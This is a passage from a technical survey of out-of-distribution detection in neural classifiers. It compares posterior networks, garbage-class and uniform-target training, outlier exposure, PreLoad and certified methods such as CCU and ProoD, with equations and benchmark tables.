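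This result is compatible with the Laplace theorem. Ulmer and Cinà prove that uncertainty stops changing, and Kristiadi and colleagues prove that, with two classes, confidence levels off below 1. A fixed level of uncertainty can still identify outliers if it is higher than the level for familiar inputs, as it was for the scaled noise on CIFAR-10. Ulmer and Cinà's theorem rules out a score that keeps rising with distance, but it doesn't determine how high the fixed level is, so it doesn't by itself prove that detection fails. The theorem doesn't apply to the infinite-feature extension because that method's noise depends on the input in a way that no fixed set of ReLU networks can reproduce.

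Ulmer and Cinà's plots for the two moons dataset show how much the level of certainty depends on disagreement among the averaged networks. A single network, dropout and an ordinary ensemble all had large open regions of constant certainty beyond the data. These regions were less apparent with an "anchored" ensemble, whose training encourages the members to differ. Ulmer and Cinà accept that sufficiently diverse members could in theory detect outliers, but say that in practice they often don't do so reliably.

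### Reducing evidence where features are rare

Posterior networks make uncertainty depend directly on how common an input's features were in training. *Natural Posterior Network* (2021) extends the idea beyond classification. Cheng, Chi and colleagues (2025) explain in *PRESCRIBE* that the method treats a prediction as a number of imaginary observations added to a prior. A density model estimates the features' training density, and multiplying this density by a fixed budget gives the number of observations, or evidence.

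For a classifier, if the prior gives a class probability p₀ with strength n₀, and the network predicts p with evidence n, the result is

(n₀p₀ + np) / (n₀ + n)

Suppose there are ten equally likely classes, the prior has a strength of 10, and the network gives one class a probability of 0.99. The final probability is 0.98 when the evidence is 1,000, but only 0.101 when the evidence is 0.01, which is almost the same as the prior probability of 0.1.

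Unlike the Laplace approximation, this method can reduce confidence even where all plausible hyperplanes classify the input the same way. In the digit tests, *Posterior Network* scored 100 on the unscaled outliers, where dropout and ensembles failed.

The model also outputs the amount of evidence behind each prediction. Cheng and colleagues use this evidence when predicting how switching genes on or off changes a cell, including genes that were not in the training data. For an unfamiliar gene, the prediction moves towards an untreated cell. The model might also predict an untreated cell because the training data gives good evidence that the gene has no effect, but the amount of evidence is then much higher. Their confidence score combines the evidence with the predicted spread of outcomes, and discarding predictions with low scores improved accuracy by more than 3% over comparable methods.

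The evidence is reliable only if the features and the density model are. When feature collapse maps a meaningless input into a cluster, the input gets that cluster's full evidence, all of it for the wrong answer.

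## Training with a garbage class or garbage examples

The remedies so far rely mainly on familiar data. Another approach adds garbage examples to the training set, so the loss includes a term for inputs outside the known classes. The designer can assign these examples to a separate garbage class, which gives a digit classifier 11 outputs instead of 10, or keep the 10 outputs and train the network to give each a probability of 0.1 for these examples.

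### The geometry of the two targets

Softmax gives equal probabilities only when the logits are equal, which in feature space happens only where the boundaries between all the known classes meet. In the earlier three-class example, they meet at a single point, the origin. A garbage class has its own region, with flat boundaries like those of any other class.

An ordinary garbage logit is linear, so far from the origin it is the largest only in directions where it grows faster than every other logit. Without biases, if the garbage logit is the largest in one direction, it is the smallest in the opposite direction, because the differences between logits all change sign. Suppose we add a garbage class to the three-class example, with a weight vector of length 2 halfway between w₁ and w₂. The garbage logit is then the largest in the 120° wedge between those two vectors. In the other two thirds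 of directions, a known class has the largest logit, and its confidence still approaches 1 far from the origin.

Because ReLU features are never negative, the garbage class would have the highest logit for all sufficiently long feature vectors if each of its weights were larger than the matching weight of every known class. But training doesn't enforce this. Ordinary outliers tend to have short feature vectors, which a network can assign to the garbage class by giving it a large bias and small weights. Distant inputs with long feature vectors can then still be assigned to a known class.

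The choice of target also affects how the network extrapolates in input space. Suppose a network has one input, with class A near x = 1, class B near x = −1 and training outliers at 4 and −4. With uniform targets, the logit gap for A over B might be 4.5 at x = 1 and fall steadily to 0 at x = 4. If no unit switches on or off beyond x = 4, the gap keeps falling. With a garbage class, the logits might be 2x for A, −2x for B and 4|x| − 5 for garbage.

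| x | Confidence with uniform targets | Probability of garbage with a garbage class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.989 (A) | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.953 (B) | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.9999 (B) | above 0.999999 |

Both networks handle the training outliers well. But at x = 10, which is on A's side, the first network gives class B a probability near 1. Its confidence would stay at 0.5 only if the two logits had exactly equal slopes beyond x = 4. In the second network, the garbage logit only has to have the steepest slope, which is a much easier condition to satisfy.

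### The case for a reject class

In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) made this argument against an earlier method. That method generated outliers just outside the training classes and trained the network to give them uniform probabilities, in the hope that low confidence would spread outwards. They pointed out that the theorem about scaled inputs still applies, because the training doesn't force the leading slopes to tie in every outer region.

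One experiment compared uniform targets with a reject class for training on outliers. It used two Gaussian classes in a plane, centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0) with variance 1. The training outliers formed a ring around each class, and the test outliers came from a square 100 units wide. The network with uniform targets was highly confident on many distant outliers, while the network with a reject class classified them as garbage. When the training outliers filled the whole square, both methods worked.

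Filling the space with garbage examples is feasible in two dimensions but not for images. Surrounding the data with a ring of examples is also hard. Vernekar and colleagues trained a generative network to produce such a ring, but even in two dimensions its samples left parts of the boundary uncovered. They also concede that they can't guarantee a classifier will assign every outer region to the reject class.

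### Training on noise: CEDA and ACET

In 2018, Hein and colleagues proposed two ways to train with noise and uniform targets. In one of them, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), half of each training batch is noise, and the loss includes the logarithm of the network's confidence on that noise. This term is smallest when the network gives all classes equal probability.

For each noise image, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) searches for a nearby image that the classifier labels with higher confidence, changing no pixel by more than 0.3, and then trains on the image it finds. The search takes 40 steps in training, while the attack in the final test takes 200.

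The table gives average confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

CEDA lowered confidence on noise but not on images found by a short search starting from the noise. ACET lowered confidence on both and had slightly lower test error than ordinary training (8.44% compared with 8.87%). Neither method changed confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, which resemble the training data far more than noise does. Confidence on images of house numbers dropped, but less than on noise, so training on noise can also lower confidence on some real images.

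ACET didn't remove the high confidence on scaled inputs. On CIFAR-10, the median factor by which uniform noise had to be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3. On CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9. On MNIST it rose from 1.5 to 3×10¹⁵, which is too large to matter in practice but still finite, as the theorem predicts.

### Shrinking the features of garbage

In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) noticed that unknown inputs already tend to have short feature vectors, and designed two losses to strengthen this tendency. They object that a garbage class forces all unknown inputs into one region of feature space, even those that share features with a known class. With uniform targets, the feature vector of such an input can keep its direction as long as it is short.

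Their entropic open-set loss uses ordinary cross-entropy for known classes. For a garbage example, it is

−(1/K) Σ ln pₖ

which is smallest when every pₖ is 1/K. If the last layer has no biases, z = 0 achieves this minimum. So does any z perpendicular to all the weight vectors, however long it is, and a small change in the direction of a long z could raise confidence sharply.

The objectosphere loss removes these other solutions by adding a term for the feature norm:

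- for a known class, λ max(ξ − ||z||, 0)²
- for garbage, λ||z||²

The first term penalises known examples whose norm is below ξ, and the second pulls garbage examples towards the origin. Dhamija and colleagues prove that, without biases, the loss for a garbage example has its only minimum at z = 0. The theorem describes where training examples should go, so it doesn't show that new garbage will be mapped to the origin.

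They tested this on a digit network with two features, using handwritten letters as training garbage and Devanagari characters as new outliers. The last column gives the share of digits that the network both accepted and classified correctly, at a threshold that let through 1% of the outliers.

| Training | Average norm, digits | Average norm, outliers | Digits accepted and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
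| Ordinary softmax | 94.9 | 32.3 | 7.8% |
| Garbage class | not reported | not reported | 75.3% |
| Entropic open-set | 50.1 | 1.5 | 95.8% |
| Objectosphere | 76.8 | 2.2 | 96.6% |

Both losses made the outliers' features more than 30 times shorter than those of digits, compared with about three times shorter after ordinary training.

Results were weaker on colour photographs. Dhamija and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using half of CIFAR-100's broad categories as garbage examples in training and the other half as new outliers. At the same 1% threshold, the network accepted and correctly classified 23.4% of familiar images with ordinary training, 34.3% with a garbage class and 36.0% with the objectosphere loss. Multiplying the softmax score by the feature norm raised the last figure to 43.3%. With house numbers as outliers, the entropic loss did worse than ordinary training (42.8%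 versus 46.0%).

The choice of training garbage also mattered. Digit networks trained with letters as garbage could reject photographs, but training with photographs did not let them reliably reject letters. Letters share strokes with digits, so rejecting them requires finer distinctions.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, applied uniform targets with large collections of real images. They took trained classifiers and, in most of the image tests, continued training for ten epochs with the loss

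cross-entropy on familiar images + 0.5 × cross-entropy between uniform probabilities and the output on outliers

The training outliers for the CIFAR classifiers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web photographs, with the CIFAR images removed. The test outliers came from other datasets. The table gives the false-alarm rate, the share of familiar images wrongly rejected at a threshold that catches 95% of outliers.

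| Familiar data | False alarms before | False alarms after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% | 0.665 | 0.906 |

The method also worked on text. With detection set to catch 90% of outliers, it cut the false-alarm rate of a film-review classifier from 74.9% to 27.3%.

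These averages include noise and other easy outliers. When the CIFAR-100 network was tested on detecting CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC rose only from 0.754 to 0.757. The scene classifier's AUROC rose from 0.615 to 0.631 on 69 scene categories absent from its training data.

Variety in the outliers mattered more than quantity. Using 50,000 of the web images worked almost as well as using many more, whereas using CIFAR-10 as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly helped. Outliers made by adding noise to familiar images didn't help the network detect new kinds of outlier, because it quickly learned to recognise the noise pattern. But real photographs helped a house-number classifier detect emojis, so training outliers don't have to resemble test outliers.

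Softmax confidence can't fall to zero, so Hendrycks and colleagues also rescaled the confidence p to (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K), which is zero when all K classes are equally likely. On an equal mix of CIFAR-10 images and outliers, with every answer on an outlier counted as wrong, temperature scaling alone left a calibration error of 19.4%. Outlier exposure reduced this to 9.3%, and rescaling reduced it further to 6.7%.

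### PreLoad: a garbage logit that outgrows the others

Rashid and colleagues designed a garbage class that must win far from the data. Their 2024 method, PreLoad, computes the garbage logit from the squares of the features:

garbage logit = Σ uⱼzⱼ² + b, with every uⱼ > 0

The known classes' logits remain linear in z. If z doubles, its contribution to those logits doubles, while its contribution to the garbage logit quadruples. LeNet-5's constant rubbish score has a similar effect.

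In the three-class example, suppose the garbage logit is 0.1||z||² − 2. Along a weight vector, the probability of garbage is 0.016 at radius 3, where the training data lies, and 0.12 at radius 10. Garbage overtakes the leading class at radius 11.7, and by radius 30 its probability is practically 1. If the coefficient were 0.01 instead of 0.1, garbage would overtake the leading class only at radius 102.

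Rashid and colleagues prove that, for any network with this extra logit, the probability of a known class can't approach 1 as the input moves outwards along a ray. They also prove that, for ReLU networks, garbage eventually becomes the most probable class along almost every ray. The second theorem assumes that no two features grow at the same rate in any outer region. Taken literally, this assumption fails whenever two features are switched off in the same region, but the argument needs only one feature to keep growing. Neither theorem gives the distance at which garbage becomes the most probable class.

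PreLoad still needs training examples of garbage to detect outliers closer to the data, and Rashid and colleagues used 300,000 web images for this. The table gives false-acceptance rates for networks trained from scratch. The distant inputs are uniform noise multiplied by 10,000. The other two columns are averages over six ordinary outlier sets, two of which are noise.

| Method | Distant inputs, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary outliers, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary outliers, CIFAR-100 |
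|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100.0% | 51.1% | 77.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 100.0% | 11.7% | 60.2% |
| Ordinary garbage class | 20.0% | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| DDU (feature density) | 0.0% | 38.0% | 66.0% |
| PreLoad | 0.0% | 6.0% | 25.9% |

The 20.0% for the ordinary garbage class is an average over five runs, with an error of ±20.0 points. One complete failure and four complete successes would give these figures. With house numbers as the familiar data, the average was 80.0% with the same error, which fits four failures in five. Whether an ordinary garbage logit covers a given set of distant inputs therefore seems to depend on the random start of training.

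PreLoad removed these failures, but on ordinary outliers it did about as well as the standard garbage class. Its squared logit protects against inputs with long feature vectors, and few benchmark outliers have them.

Hendrycks and colleagues found a reject class less competitive than uniform targets, but Rashid and colleagues found a garbage class much better than uniform targets on most datasets. Part of the difference may come from the scores. Rashid and colleagues used the probability of garbage for the garbage class and the largest class probability for uniform targets. For Tiny ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues raised the AUROC of outlier exposure from 0.922 to 0.955 just by switching to a score that uses all the class probabilities.

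### Certificates from a second model

Other methods leave the classifier's softmax in place and add a second model that estimates s, the probability that the input is familiar. The final probability of class k is then

s × (softmax probability of k) + (1 − s) / K

The softmax probability can't exceed 1, so confidence is at most 1/K + (1 − 1/K)s. With ten classes, s = 0.2 limits confidence to 0.28, even when the softmax probability is 1. An upper limit on s throughout a region therefore gives an upper limit on confidence there.

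Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), by Meinke and Hein, calculates s from two density models, one for familiar images and one for web images, each made of 100 Gaussians. Unlike PreLoad's theorems, their theorem about distant inputs gives an explicit distance beyond which confidence is within a chosen margin of 1/K.

They also prove a limit on CCU's confidence that holds for every point within a given radius of an input. The limit is calculated by comparing the highest density the familiar model could have in that region with the lowest density the web-image model could have there. With ten classes, they chose regions around uniform noise where CCU's confidence was guaranteed to stay below 0.11. Every other method they tested failed on at least one dataset when attacked within those regions.

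Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) acknowledge in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* that Gaussian mixtures are too crude to give useful limits around realistic images. An alternative, interval bound propagation, tracks the lowest and highest value each unit could take. If two pixels can each change by 0.1 and a unit gives them weights of 2 and −1, its input can change by at most 0.3. Each layer's limits are used to calculate the next layer's, up to the output. The calculation assumes the worst case for every unit at once, so the limits become looser with depth.

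*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) trained classifiers to keep these limits low around outliers, and the guarantees extended to outlier datasets not used in training. But the method, called GOOD, required shallow networks, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 91%.

Meinke and colleagues avoid this drawback with ProoD, which applies the limits only to a separate network that estimates s. The classifier can have any design, and they report almost no loss of accuracy. They also force the separate network's output weights to be negative. Because ReLU features are never negative, longer feature vectors can then only lower s, which also prevents high confidence far from the data.

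| Method | Distant inputs | Inputs close to a given outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure, entropic open-set, objectosphere | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| ACET | no guarantee | tested with attacks, not proved |
| Ordinary garbage class | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| PreLoad | proved, without a distance | no guarantee |
| CCU | proved, with a distance | proved, useful mainly around noise |
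| GOOD | no guarantee | proved for each image checked |
| ProoD | proved | proved for each image checked |

Failed attacks are weaker evidence that a defence works than a proof is, because a better attack may still succeed. Meinke and colleagues broke two published defences with better attacks.

None of these guarantees covers realistic unknown classes as a whole. GOOD and ProoD can calculate an upper limit on confidence for any photograph, but nothing ensures that the limit will be low enough to be useful for a class absent from training. A certificate around an outlier guarantees only that small changes to that outlier won't raise the confidence above the limit.

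### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure in 2025 on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with the TIN-597 photographs as outliers. Detection improved on most sets with new classes, but not on MNIST digits, which look very different from photographs. The network also became less accurate on familiar images, and its accuracy on shifted images of known classes fell by over 10%. In earlier tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, the error rate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images rose only from 5.16% to 5.27%. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to depend on the training set-up and the outliers, and testing only on ordinary images can miss part of it.

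Li and colleagues also trained a small classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its garbage class. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as garbage but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the garbage class.

In 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues tested adding extra labels at test time instead of training on garbage. Adding the outliers' true names helped far more than adding the names of related classes, which also suggests that it matters which kinds of garbage a model is prepared for.
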